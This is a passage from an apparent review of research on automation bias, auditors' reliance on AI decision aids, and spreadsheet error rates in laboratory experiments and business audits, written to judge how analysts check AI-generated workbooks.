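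For an analyst, missing advice would be an error message or a blank growth rate from an AI tool, and wrong advice would be an incorrect growth rate of 5% with a sentence explaining it. If the result carries over, the blank cell is much safer than the wrong figure. Wickens and colleagues accordingly recommend that aids show when their advice is less certain. How much that would help depends on whether the tool reports lower confidence when it is wrong.

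In a talk at NASA, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree. Automation helps while it works, but the more it does, the more damage it causes when it fails. On this view, an assistant that builds the whole forecast should save the analyst more time than one that suggests a formula, but leave the analyst in a worse position when it goes wrong.

### Decision aids in audit and tax

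Well before AI, accountants used decision aids such as checklists for assessing the risk of fraud and software for preparing tax returns. Glover, Prawitt and Spilker (1997), in *The Influence of Decision Aids on User Behavior*, raised the concern that inexperienced people would work through structured aids like these mechanically and learn less from the task. That matters in accounting because juniors learn mostly on the job. Bainbridge had a similar worry about later generations of plant operators.

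Their other concern was that people might rely on an aid even when they know it leaves out something relevant. Suppose a junior analyst has a forecasting template with lines for units, price and growth, and none for returns. The analyst knows that customers send furniture back but fills in only the lines provided. This omission is harder to notice than a wrong instruction in a cockpit because nothing the template displays is false.

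*Tax software versus paper return* (2008) offers some evidence that software changes how hard people think. Students at a university in the American Midwest prepared an individual tax return from the same information, either on paper forms or with tax software. Those who used paper reported more mental effort. This is weak evidence of complacency, because the students rated themselves and software ought to save effort by doing the arithmetic. The ratings also don't show whether the effort saved would have caught errors.

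A decision aid can be accurate when a firm adopts it and become inaccurate later. *An Examination of Decision Aid Reliance in a Dynamic Environment* studies this problem using a management accounting task, predicting factory overhead costs, in which a decision support system's recommendations become inaccurate partway through. According to the paper, people often fail to make full use of good decision aids, but relying on one that nobody has updated for new conditions leads to poor decisions. A firm could therefore use a tool too little in its first year and rely on it too much in its fifth.

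### Auditors who discount the machine

The best-known experiment on auditors and AI found that they gave AI too little weight. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) studied "algorithm aversion", the tendency to discount advice from a computer more than the same advice from a person. The auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimate when the contradicting evidence came from the audit firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

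An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the case in full. The participants were 170 audit seniors at the four largest accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience. Their fictional client was a bank estimating its allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans it expects not to recover. The audit firm's own evidence suggested that the allowance was too small and that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank had valued the property securing its loans using only the two most favourable of three price indices. Its managers were confident in their method and did not want to change the allowance.

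The researchers varied two things. The audit firm's evidence came either from its in-house valuation group or from an AI system, with the same report in both cases. The bank's estimates came either from a uniform procedure based on market data or from the judgement of its loan officers and analysts. The auditors then proposed a correction, and these were the averages:

| How the bank made its estimates | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from an AI system |
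|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Uniform procedure | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

Auditors gave the AI's evidence much less weight only when the bank's own method looked rigorous. They rated both sources as about equally credible to their firm, so they did not think the firm doubted the AI. The procedure made the bank's figures look better but did not reduce their bias, because managers still chose the index.

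This result calls for caution. The researchers excluded 29 people who had misremembered who supplied the evidence or how the bank made its estimates, and when they are included, the interaction between the two factors is no longer statistically significant. The case also has no correct answer, so it measures how much weight auditors gave the evidence and can't show how many of them were wrong. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, a figure that must be far higher now.

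Later work suggests that the reaction depends on presentation. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that auditors probably take a shortcut and judge evidence by whether its source is human, particularly when they are not thinking hard about it. According to Gies College of Business (2025), Ulla and Commerford found that how a firm describes an AI system's ability to adapt also affects how much people rely on it. If so, auditors' aversion is probably not settled enough to protect them from over-reliance.

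### When people over-rely and when they discount

The cockpit and audit studies put people in different positions, which may explain why their findings look contradictory. Skitka's students were busy, and the aid gave them an instruction at the moment they had to act. To reject it, they had to look elsewhere and come up with a different answer. The auditors already had two finished answers, one supported by the machine's output and the other by the client's managers, and choosing the first meant arguing with the client.

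In both cases many people accepted whatever was easier to accept. The source of the evidence also mattered, since auditors with the same client and the same awkward conversation ahead of them proposed much larger corrections when it came from human specialists. As a possible reason, *Complex Estimates* cites research suggesting that people expect computers to be perfect and so lose faith in them quickly after seeing a mistake. The same analyst may therefore discount a tool just after catching an error and stop checking it after a long run of correct outputs.

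An analyst who asks an assistant to build a forecast is much more like the students, with no rival forecast and a close deadline. An auditor whose firm's system disagrees with a client has two competing views to weigh. Both situations matter for accuracy, but discounting a machine's correct warning is not careful checking, and the auditors who proposed $11.2 million had found nothing wrong with the AI's evidence.

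### From the cockpit to the office

The biggest difference between these experiments and office work is how often the automation failed. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, once every five or six minutes. The analyst with fifty forecasts a month and a 2% error rate would encounter one failure a month. People who encounter failures so rarely will probably miss a larger share of them. The experiment by Wickens and colleagues supports this, since it tested the first failure after a run without failures, but that run lasted several trials, not several months.

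When an aid rarely fails, people can miss a larger share of its failures and still miss only a few. Suppose Skitka's aid had failed on 2 events in 100 instead of 12, and people had got both wrong. If they did as well as before on the other 98, they would have got about 92 of the 100 right, against 82 for people without the aid. Each of the two errors would have to be more than six times as harmful as an ordinary error to cancel out the gain. That might be true in a cockpit, or in a forecast used to decide whether to sign a lease. But the gain came from a task in which the aid reminded people to press buttons, and there is no reason to expect the same gain from an AI tool that writes formulas.

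Office work is safer because it allows more time to catch an error. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, and the problem could no longer be caught. A spreadsheet total that leaves out the last row stays that way until someone notices, so the analyst, the manager and the client each have a chance to click on the cell and find the mistake.

But checking was far easier in the cockpit than it is for an analyst. The correct reading was on the same screen and participants knew it was always accurate, so they could check at a glance. To check a 5% growth rate, an analyst may have to read last year's accounts, ask the sales team about their plans and decide whom to believe. If people fail to make such a quick check, they probably won't make one that takes an afternoon.

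*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review from health care, selected 40 studies from 890 papers to test the prevailing view that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks to do at once. It found the bias in single tasks too, typically when people had to make a diagnosis and the automation's answer was hard to verify. In the 1993 experiment, people with nothing else to do caught failures easily, but those malfunctions were easy to see. Reviewing a financial model is more like making a diagnosis, so an analyst with no other work to do may still accept the assumptions in a generated workbook. The evidence is uneven, as few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

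*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested an office-like task, in which people prescribed medicines on a computer that warned them of possible errors. They missed prescribing errors when the system gave no warning and acted on false warnings. Neither interruptions nor harder tasks made this worse, contrary to what the researchers expected. Correct warnings greatly reduced prescribing errors, much as Skitka's aid had improved performance when it was right.

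The findings about warnings may apply most directly to generative AI. Microsoft and Anthropic tell users to check what their spreadsheet assistants produce. Skitka told participants that the automated aid could be wrong and showed them where to find the right answer, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. In the follow-up experiment, some participants were told to verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" on the screen each time. Neither measure detectably reduced errors. Explaining how others had been misled did reduce commission errors, from an average of 3.84 out of 6 with the usual training to 2.59, but participants missed just as many events when the aid gave no prompt.

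## Experiments on building and inspecting spreadsheets

Researchers have measured how often people make errors when they build spreadsheets without AI, and how many errors people find when they inspect spreadsheets. These two rates are the baseline for judging work done with AI.

### Building a spreadsheet from a description

In most of the experiments, participants read a description of a problem and build a spreadsheet to solve it. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) prints one such problem in full. Participants must prepare a two-year projected income statement for a company that sells microwave slow cookers to restaurants. The description gives salaries, monthly rent, the tax rate, the cost of making each cooker, and a price that rises by 10% in the second year. Because the problem has a known solution, researchers can find every error in the finished spreadsheets.

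The main measure is the cell error rate, the share of cells that are wrong. Researchers usually count an error once, in the cell where it occurs, and ignore cells that are wrong only because they depend on it. Panko reports an average rate of 3.9% across 14 experiments in which 967 people worked alone. Programmers make errors at a similar rate. In four large collections of software inspections, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines of code contained an error. Panko concludes that the errors come from the normal limits of human thinking, not from spreadsheet software.

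The 3.9% figure is rough because the experiments counted different things. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, lists one experiment with an error rate of 21%, but that experiment looked only at formula cells and counted errors before participants could correct them. People correct many of their errors as they work. Floyd and Pyun (1987), in *Errors in Spreadsheet Use*, videotaped 14 experienced users doing four tasks each and counted over 450 errors, or about eight per person per task. According to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008), people get about 10% of formulas wrong when they first enter them, and at least half of those errors are gone by the time they finish.

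Easier problems reduce the error rate, but not enough to make most people's work safe to use unchecked. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko asked 72 students to prepare a bid for building a wall, a task chosen because it was fairly simple and needed no specialist knowledge. Only 1.7% of cells were wrong, but 38% of the spreadsheets contained at least one error.

Experience may help somewhat. Another experiment with the wall task found error rates of 2.2% for undergraduates, 2.1% for MBA students with little experience building spreadsheets, and 1.1% for MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, too few to rule out that experience really does halve the error rate. Studies of other kinds of work often find that inexperienced people make about twice as many errors as experienced ones.

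Experienced spreadsheet developers still make many errors. In a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould, nine highly experienced developers each built three spreadsheets. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 44% contained an error, or 63% counting omissions, and every developer made at least one error.

Most participants in the other experiments were students, and most of their spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* questions whether laboratory results are relevant to real work, and notes that nobody had watched people make errors while building spreadsheets on the job. Experts who inspected spreadsheets used in business have found broadly similar error rates, although researchers disagree about how to count the errors.

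### Logic, mechanical and omission errors

In 1996, Panko and Halverson divided quantitative errors, which make a final figure wrong, into logic, mechanical and omission errors. Their categories don't cover qualitative errors, such as typing a growth rate of 5% directly into ten formulas instead of referring to one cell. The forecast is correct today, but someone who later changes the rate may miss one of the ten.

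The classification is fairly reliable. When Panko and Halverson separately examined the spreadsheets from one experiment, they found the same 209 errors and disagreed about how to classify only one mistake, made by three participants who added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. A finished spreadsheet doesn't show whether someone misunderstood what income is or pressed the wrong key. One researcher called the mistake a logic error and the other a mechanical error, and they settled on mechanical.

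The mix of errors depends heavily on the task. Panko gives the shares for an experiment with Halverson, one with Sprague that used the wall task, and a set of income statements by 82 people:

| Experiment | Logic | Mechanical | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko and Halverson | 45% | 23% | 31% |
| Panko and Sprague (wall) | 44% | 3% | 53% |
| Income statements | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The shares for the income statements add up to only 90%. Panko attributes the many omissions in the wall task to its wording, which said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days. Participants often left one of those numbers out of the calculation. Most real requests are less orderly than a word problem, so the laboratory shares are a poor guide to the mix of errors in an office.

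People are also more likely to notice some types of error than others. In a 1984 study by Allwood, students made 327 errors while solving mathematical problems. About 60% were errors in carrying out a step, such as a wrong calculation, and the students caught 83% of these as they worked. Skipped steps made up 9% of the errors, but the students caught none of them, so skipped steps made up 29% of the errors that remained.

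Someone who notices an error may not be able to convince anyone else. Panko and Halverson watched students build spreadsheets in groups and saw groups ignore members who correctly warned of certain errors, which they called "Cassandra errors". A wrong growth assumption of 5% could easily be one, because a colleague who doubts it has no way to prove it wrong.

### How small error rates add up

If *e* is the chance that a cell is wrong, the chance that it is right is 1 − *e*. Suppose a final figure depends on *n* cells and errors in them are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely. The chance that all *n* cells are right is then (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance that at least one is wrong, which normally makes the final figure wrong too, is

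**1 − (1 − *e*)^*n***

| Cell error rate | 10 linked cells | 25 linked cells | 100 linked cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 33% | 63% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

*Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reports that many people, when told that 5% of a spreadsheet's formulas are wrong, put the chance that it contains an error at only 15% or 20%. With just ten formulas, the chance is already 40%.

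An error rate of 0.1% is about as low as software companies get before they release a program. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, say that these companies typically spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing and inspection to reach that rate. If 0.1% of a spreadsheet's cells had errors, about one in ten figures that depend on 100 cells would still be wrong.

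Errors are seldom completely independent. Someone who misunderstands how tax works, for example, may get several cells wrong. When errors cluster, fewer spreadsheets contain them, so the formula overstates the share that are wrong. In the wall experiment, however, the formula slightly understated it. Students made an average of 0.4 errors per spreadsheet, which at a cell error rate of 1.7% implies about 24 cells. The formula predicts that about a third of spreadsheets that size would contain an error, and 38% did. Errors in an AI-generated workbook might cluster more if the tool repeats one mistake on every line.

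When the calculation is applied to a real workbook, a formula that someone writes once and copies down a column should usually count as one cell, because that person had only one chance to get the method wrong. The result does not measure the size of the error. Panko and Halverson suspected that quite a few errors are too small to matter or would still lead to the right decision.

### Looking for errors

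Other experiments give people a finished spreadsheet and ask them to find its errors. Panko reports that in nine of these, with over 1,000 participants in total, people found 60% of the errors on average. The participants had no AI tool to rely on, so missing 40% of the errors in a generated workbook is not by itself evidence that AI has made a reviewer complacent.

Rushing doesn't seem to be the main reason inspectors miss errors. In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students looked for eight seeded errors in an experiment designed to prevent hasty inspection. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. The detection rate came close to 90% only for typing errors and wrong cell references in short formulas. It was much lower for logic errors, omissions and mechanical errors in long formulas.

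A 2004 experiment by Anderson shows how much depends on the error. His 65 participants had used spreadsheets for an average of 6.8 years. They searched for 15 seeded errors in a simulated version of Excel and found 37% on average. Aurigemma and Panko give the results for each error:

| Seeded error | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| Variable left out | 58% |
| Wrong range | 57% |
| Sum includes extra cells | 57% |
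| Operations in the wrong order | 57% |
| "25" typed instead of the cell reference C25 | 55% |
| Range stops short | 52% |
| Error with COUNTIF, which counts cells that meet a condition | 51% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Values summed that should not be | 17% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Another COUNTIF error | 8% |
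| Error with VLOOKUP, which finds a value in a table | 6% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% |

The total in the furniture forecast leaves out the meeting tables because the range in its formula ends too early. About half of Anderson's participants missed that kind of error, and about two-thirds missed a typing error in the data, such as a desk price of £205 instead of £250. No participant found all the errors.

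A missing variable was the easiest error to find, even though omissions are supposed to be hard to notice. This is probably because participants could read the formula it was missing from. If a forecast has no line for returns, a reviewer has no formula to read and has to think of returns unprompted.

Knowing spreadsheets well doesn't seem to make people much better at finding errors in them. In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, described in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), participants found 56% of errors. Certified accountants found slightly more than MBA students, but experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones, although they finished sooner. In a 2007 study by Bishop and McDaid, however, professionals found more formula errors than students did. They found far fewer clerical errors, such as misspelled labels, perhaps because nobody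 had told them to look for those.

Seeded errors may be easier to find than real ones. Software engineers have found that people tend to plant simple errors, and that the results predict how many easy errors remain in a program but not how many hard ones. Few of the errors in Anderson's spreadsheet involved missing logic or took business knowledge to spot. Aurigemma and Panko therefore gave students spreadsheets containing errors that other students had made by accident. The students detected errors at rates comparable to those in the seeded experiments, which suggests that the 60% figure isn't just a product of seeding. But these spreadsheets also came from a short exercise with a known answer, and students both built and checked them.

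For a figure that depends on 25 cells, one inspection that finds 60% of errors would cut the chance of an error from 63% to about a third. It would also change the mix of errors. *Thinking is Bad* gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips and lapses, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and almost zero for faults in the overall model, such as omissions. If checkers found 90% of mechanical errors, half of logic errors and no omissions, then with the mix from Panko and Halverson's experiment, omissions would rise from 31% of errors before checking to over half of those left.

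### Confidence in finished work

In one experiment, Panko asked students who had just built the slow-cooker income statement to estimate the chance that it contained an error. The 35 students who worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made an error. Students who worked in groups of three estimated 13%, and 27% of the groups had made an error. The groups' estimates were closer to their actual error rate, mostly because they made fewer errors.

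Students also thought they were less likely than other people to have made an error. When one class saw the results, Panko asked those who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought they were among the few who had got it right, and well over half did. Brown and Gould's experienced developers also rated themselves "quite confident", four on a five-point scale, although 63% of their spreadsheets contained errors.

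Panko attributes this overconfidence mainly to a lack of feedback. Few people who build spreadsheets ever learn how many errors they left in them. A programming error often crashes the program, while a spreadsheet error usually just produces another number. Bridge players, who analyse the result of every hand, are good at judging how likely they are to be right. Blackjack dealers see just as many results but have no reason to study them, and they are no better at judging this than anyone else.

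Skipping a check also brings an immediate reward. An analyst who skips one usually finishes early and hears no complaint, much as a driver who speeds usually arrives early without an accident. Finding a few errors can make analysts overconfident in their ability to find them, so they stop looking too soon.

This is very close to the explanation for complacency about automation, in which light checking reveals few failures and so seems justified. An analyst who used to build forecasts and now generates them with a tool may therefore have gone from being overconfident in their own work to being overconfident in the tool's. The spreadsheet experiments can't show which overconfidence is greater.

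In a second experiment, reported in *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko told some participants what share of earlier participants had made errors on the same task. This made them less overconfident and reduced errors somewhat, but not enough to make their spreadsheets safe.

### When editing breaks a correct formula

Most building experiments end when the spreadsheet is finished, but people keep adding rows, sorting tables and moving things around. *Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) studies the errors that these changes cause. Suppose the furniture supplier adds an eleventh product directly below the tenth. The formula for the total still covers only the original ten. Excel displays a warning, but Google Sheets neither warns the user nor extends the range.

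The researchers gave 25 people, with an average age of about 23, tasks that were likely to break formulas. Twelve used Google Sheets and the rest used Kale, a prototype that allows formulas to refer only to single cells, whole rows or whole columns. Nobody could use generative AI. These are the results for Google Sheets, leaving out people whose other mistakes kept them from encountering the problem:

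| Change to the spreadsheet | Left an error in the result |
|---|---|
| Adding a column next to an averaged range | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Sorting rows that contain named cells | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Adding entries to a list, including at the top and bottom | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Sorting rows that a formula refers to | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Adding rows for a new class of students | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Moving the first and last rows of a range | 3 of 10 (30%) |
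| Copying a formula that needs a fixed reference | 0 of 11 (0%) |

Of the seven people who left an error after adding entries to the list, four had noticed a problem and tried to correct the formula, but had fixed only one end of the range.

Kale users left no errors in five of the seven situations, including both that involved sorting. But 11 of the 13 left an error after adding a column next to an averaged range, and Kale created a new problem for two people when they moved rows. The difference in overall correctness wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

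The error rates in Google Sheets, which Coblenz and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude higher than Panko's 3.9%, measure something different. Panko's figure is the share of cells with an error of any kind, whereas the 83% in Google Sheets is the share of people who made one particular error that the task was designed to provoke. A closer comparison is with the 86% of students working alone who left at least one error in the slow-cooker statement, which is about as high as the worst result in Google Sheets.

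Each percentage is based on only 9 to 12 people, so the exact rates are uncertain, and the researchers say that nobody has yet measured how often these situations arise in real work. Still, their results show that checking a workbook once, when it is new, isn't enough. Even if every formula is right when an analyst or an AI tool finishes the workbook, one can go wrong the next time somebody adds a row.

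## Audits of spreadsheets in business use

Articles about spreadsheet risk often report that 94% of business spreadsheets contain errors, a figure that comes from field audits. The news item *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024) attributed it to a recent study led by Pak-Lok Poon. But Panko had already calculated the same percentage from audits published between 1995 and 2004, so the news item was probably repeating that earlier figure.

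### The audits behind the 94%

Auditors found errors in 80 of the 85 spreadsheets in Panko's calculation. Two accounting firms, Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, inspected just over half. The consulting firm Mercer audited another 30, which Lawrence and Lee reported on. The rest came from Hicks, from Lukasic, and from Butler, who worked for the British tax agency HM Customs and Excise.

| Audit | Spreadsheets | With errors | What counted |
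|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks (1995) | 1 | 1 | Any wrong cell |
| Coopers & Lybrand (1997) | 23 | 21 | A final figure off by at least 5% |
| KPMG (1998) | 22 | 20 | "Major" errors |
| Lukasic (1998) | 2 | 2 | Any wrong cell |
| Butler (2000) | 7 | 6 | Errors large enough to require more tax |
| Lawrence and Lee (2004) | 30 | 30 | Any issue the auditor raised |

Hicks's audit of a capital budgeting spreadsheet at NYNEX, an American telephone company, was probably the most thorough. The developer explained each module to a team of three, who then checked formulas and cell references, ran test data through parts of the model and used Excel's auditing tool. The team found 45 errors. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, note that even a fairly small percentage error in that budget would have come to several hundred million dollars. Lukasic rebuilt two spreadsheets in a financial modelling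 language and found that the results of one were off by 16%, but he reported this to Panko privately and did not publish it.

Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG did their audits commercially. Firms seldom pay an accountant to inspect a small, simple spreadsheet, so these were probably larger and more important than most. *Investigating the use of Software Agents to Reduce The Risk* (2008) reports the Coopers & Lybrand result for spreadsheets with more than 150 rows. Accounts of the KPMG audit disagree. Panko reports major errors in 91% of the models, *Investigating the use of Software Agents* reports major errors in 95%, and Rajalingham (2008), in *Classification of Spreadsheet Errors*, reports at least five errors of any kind in 95%. The gap between 91% and 95% is only one model out of 22, so the disagreement about whether the errors had to be major matters much more.

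Butler's seven spreadsheets were not typical tax spreadsheets either. In 1992 he had reported errors in only 11% of 273 spreadsheets from small businesses, again counting only errors that required more tax. By 2000 the figure was six out of seven (86%). Inspecting every formula takes a long time, and *Risk Assessment For Spreadsheet Developments* (Butler, 2008) explains how tax inspectors decided which spreadsheets to inspect in full. They estimated how much money was at stake, then judged how likely errors were by asking, for example, whether the developer understood the tax rules and whether anyone had tested the file. They could stop at any stage, so the spreadsheets they inspected in full were the ones most likely to be wrong. If they chose the seven this way, the 86% mainly reflects how good they were at picking spreadsheets that contained errors.

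Lawrence and Lee's 100% figure is for unfinished models. Mercer's auditors raised issues with the first version of each model, and the developers then revised it six times on average before it was complete.

Panko's 94% also leaves out older audits that found fewer errors. Davies and Ikin found major errors in four of 19 spreadsheets in 1987, and Cragg and King found errors in five of 20 in 1993. In a tally from 2000, Panko reported errors in 24% of the 367 spreadsheets audited up to then, and in 91% of the 54 audited from 1997 on. He thinks the later auditors used better methods, which is plausible, since Cragg and King's one auditor spent only about two hours on each file. But Butler's 273 small-business spreadsheets make up most of the 367, and the later auditors also looked at different kinds of spreadsheet.

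### How many spreadsheets are materially wrong

Large spreadsheets nearly always contain an error. The models that Lawrence and Lee described had an average of 2,182 unique formulas, meaning formulas not copied from another cell. If 0.1% of these were wrong, the rate for newly released software, and the errors were independent, 89% of models that size would contain at least one. A careful firm and a careless one could therefore both have errors in around 94% of their models, even if the careful firm had two trivial errors per model and the careless one had a hundred serious ones.

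Several of the audits counted only serious errors. Coopers & Lybrand, KPMG and Butler together found them in 47 of 52 spreadsheets, or 90%. This is the best evidence that most large spreadsheets are materially wrong, but it comes from spreadsheets that clients or tax inspectors had picked out for inspection. Panko separately interviewed two professional spreadsheet auditors, and both suggested that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. That is presumably a stricter test than being 5% off, but that difference can hardly explain the whole gap between 5% and 90%. Panko and Ordway acknowledge that hard data on material errors are lacking.

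Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson, of Dartmouth College's business school, examined Panko's averages in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*. The version they examined included three more workbooks, audited by Clermont, and also averaged 94%. They pointed out that three of its seven sources were unpublished and that most gave little or no information about how the auditors defined or looked for errors.

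They had a more serious objection to Panko's average cell error rate of 5.2%. Thirty of the 43 spreadsheets behind it came from Lawrence and Lee, with a rate of 6.9%. But that rate was the share of unique formulas that auditors had asked about in a spreadsheet's first version, and some of those formulas may have been right. The other 13 spreadsheets had an average error rate of about 1.3%.

Powell and his colleagues concluded that a manager who asked how common errors are could not get a reliable answer. They did not conclude that errors are rare, and they found no study of actual spreadsheets that did.

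### An audit with published rules

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) then tried to produce better evidence. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* sets out an 11-step procedure, which they applied to 50 spreadsheets. Some came from organisations such as consulting companies, a bank and an energy firm, and others came from the web. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training.

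The auditors began by running two auditing programs. One drew a map of each worksheet that marked every cell as a label, a number or a formula and showed which formulas were copies, so a cell that broke the pattern stood out. They then investigated the cells the software had flagged, read every formula they had not yet reviewed, and changed some inputs to see whether the results made sense. They counted each error once, however many cells it affected, and counted the affected cells separately. If a total uses the wrong range and someone copies it into three more cells, that is one error and four wrong cells.

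| Type of error | Errors | Cells affected |
|---|---|---|
| Number typed into a formula | 182 | 2,111 |
| Reference to the wrong cell | 159 | 1,074 |
| Wrong logic | 106 | 1,389 |
| Copying and pasting | 17 | 206 |
| Something left out of a formula | 13 | 65 |
| Wrong input data | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | **483** | **4,855** |

The auditors found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets, again 94%. Cells with errors made up 1.79% of the 270,722 formulas. But the most common error was a number typed into a formula, which is often only a qualitative error. Without those cells, the rate is 1.0%. Powell and his colleagues put the rate between 0.8% and 1.8%, depending on how an error is defined.

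These rates are probably too low. The auditors could not talk to the developers, and they accepted a suspicious formula unless they were sure it was wrong. Aurigemma and Panko object that the auditors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, including time for running the software and recording errors, and may have missed the kinds of error that software can't detect. The types of error the auditors found also suggest an undercount. Omissions were 3% of the total, compared with 31% in Panko and Halverson's experiment, where the researchers knew what the spreadsheet should contain. Outside auditors who opened the furniture supplier's forecast could not know that it should include returns.

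The auditing program that tested individual cells flagged only 36% of those with errors, and 90% of its flags were false alarms. Powell and his colleagues still thought that auditing with software was far more effective than reading formulas without it.

### Errors that changed a figure

Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, studied how much harm errors do by correcting them and seeing what changed. They examined 25 spreadsheets, five each from a financial services firm, a manufacturer, a college and two consulting companies. Two researchers audited each file independently, then went through every suspicious item with the person who had built the spreadsheet. They raised 381 issues, of which 117 were errors and the rest were poor practices or not problems at all.

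Correcting 47 of the 117 errors changed nothing. Often a formula referred to the wrong cell, but the right cell contained the same number. The other 70 errors changed at least one figure, and 47 of those changed it by less than 10%. The largest changed a figure by over $110 million.

Counting by spreadsheet gives a better idea of how often a user would have a problem:

| Worst error in the spreadsheet | Spreadsheets (of 25) |
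|---|---|
| Any confirmed error | 16 (64%) |
| Changed a figure | 11 (44%) |
| Changed a figure by at least 5% | 9 (36%) |
| Changed a figure by at least 10% | 8 (32%) |
| Changed a figure by more than 100% | 4 (16%) |

(The last three rows leave out one spreadsheet for which the researchers could not calculate a percentage change.)

Coopers & Lybrand also used a threshold of 5%, and found that 91% of its spreadsheets exceeded it, compared with 36% here. The 36% may be too low, because volunteers chose which of their own spreadsheets to submit and had some say in what counted as an error. It may also overstate material error, because many of the spreadsheets had no single final result. The researchers instead measured each error's effect on the affected cell they judged most important, and nobody may have used that cell to make a decision. With only 25 spreadsheets, even a random sample would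 have left the true share anywhere from about 20% to 55%. Still, 36% is a more useful starting point than 94%, because it comes from errors that researchers confirmed and corrected.

Errors were also very unevenly spread. Two spreadsheets from the college contained 66 of the 117, while two others from the same college had none. One of the consulting companies had no errors in any of its five spreadsheets. Powell and his colleagues credited its highly educated staff and a culture that demanded excellence. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) argues that education and culture could not be enough, and that the firm must have had several people test every cell, or else used some effective method that nobody has described. (It gives the total number of errors as 177, repeating a misprint in the original, whose table adds up to 117.)

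Powell and his colleagues saw no sign that the most important spreadsheets were the best, as they would have been if firms checked most where they had most to lose, although they did not measure this. One of the best spreadsheets they audited scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where somebody would quickly notice a mistake such as giving someone two shifts in a row. Some of the most error-prone spreadsheets calculated a financial firm's tax liabilities, which ran into billions of dollars.

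Most of the developers had done no testing. When asked what kept them from building better spreadsheets, they most often blamed time pressure. Some already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but had left it because the answer was correct or close enough. Of about 800 finance professionals Panko surveyed during a 2005 webcast, 88% said their firms used spreadsheets of material importance in financial reporting, but only 16% said their firms tested nearly all of them. Panko and Ordway report that most respondents who said "testing" meant looking the spreadsheet over. Anyone who finds that an office barely checks its AI-generated workbooks should therefore first ask how much it checked the ones people built by hand.

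### What managers say about bad decisions

A wrong figure does no harm if nobody acts on it. Measuring the damage properly would require following a decision from the spreadsheet to its outcome and working out what would have happened with the right figure. According to *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, essentially nobody has done this.

Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann instead interviewed 45 managers whose organisations relied on spreadsheets. Of the 44 who answered a question about risk, 25 (57%) agreed that spreadsheet errors were a significant threat to decisions. Another ten used spreadsheets to inform decisions but weren't particularly worried, and the rest did not use them directly for decisions. These answers don't measure how many decisions went wrong, because managers can't report the effects of errors they never discovered. Panko and Ordway also point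 out that a company can easily blame a failed acquisition on unforeseen events even if the real cause was a spreadsheet error.

Of the kinds of error they had seen, the managers mentioned inaccurate data most often, followed by errors inherited from reused spreadsheets. Yet wrong data accounted for only six of the 483 errors in the 50-spreadsheet audit, probably because managers find out about bad data when a customer or colleague disputes a number, while an auditor with only the file has nothing to check the data against.

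### Do laboratory error rates apply to offices?

Powell, Baker and Lawson warn against assuming that laboratory error rates, which average 3.9% of cells, apply in business. Participants in laboratory experiments usually spend a short time building a small spreadsheet that nobody will use. A business spreadsheet may have several developers, and people can correct it over years of use.

Business spreadsheets are larger than laboratory spreadsheets, most of which had 25 to 50 cells. Hermans and Murphy-Hill analysed a collection from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, which became public through legal proceedings. Panko reports that it included 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas, containing 20,277,835 formula cells, or about 2,200 per file. McDaid and colleagues found even more formulas per file, an average of over 4,000, in 65,806 spreadsheets on department servers at two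 organisations.

The Enron collection is better evidence of the size of spreadsheets than of their error rates. Burn-Callander (2015), in *Stupid errors in spreadsheets could lead to Britain's next corporate disaster*, wrote that it contained thousands of inaccuracies, but even 10,000 wrong cells would be only 0.05% of its formula cells. Auditing the collection at 3.25 hours per file would take one person about 15 years.

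The few field audits that give cell error rates mostly found rates below 3.9%:

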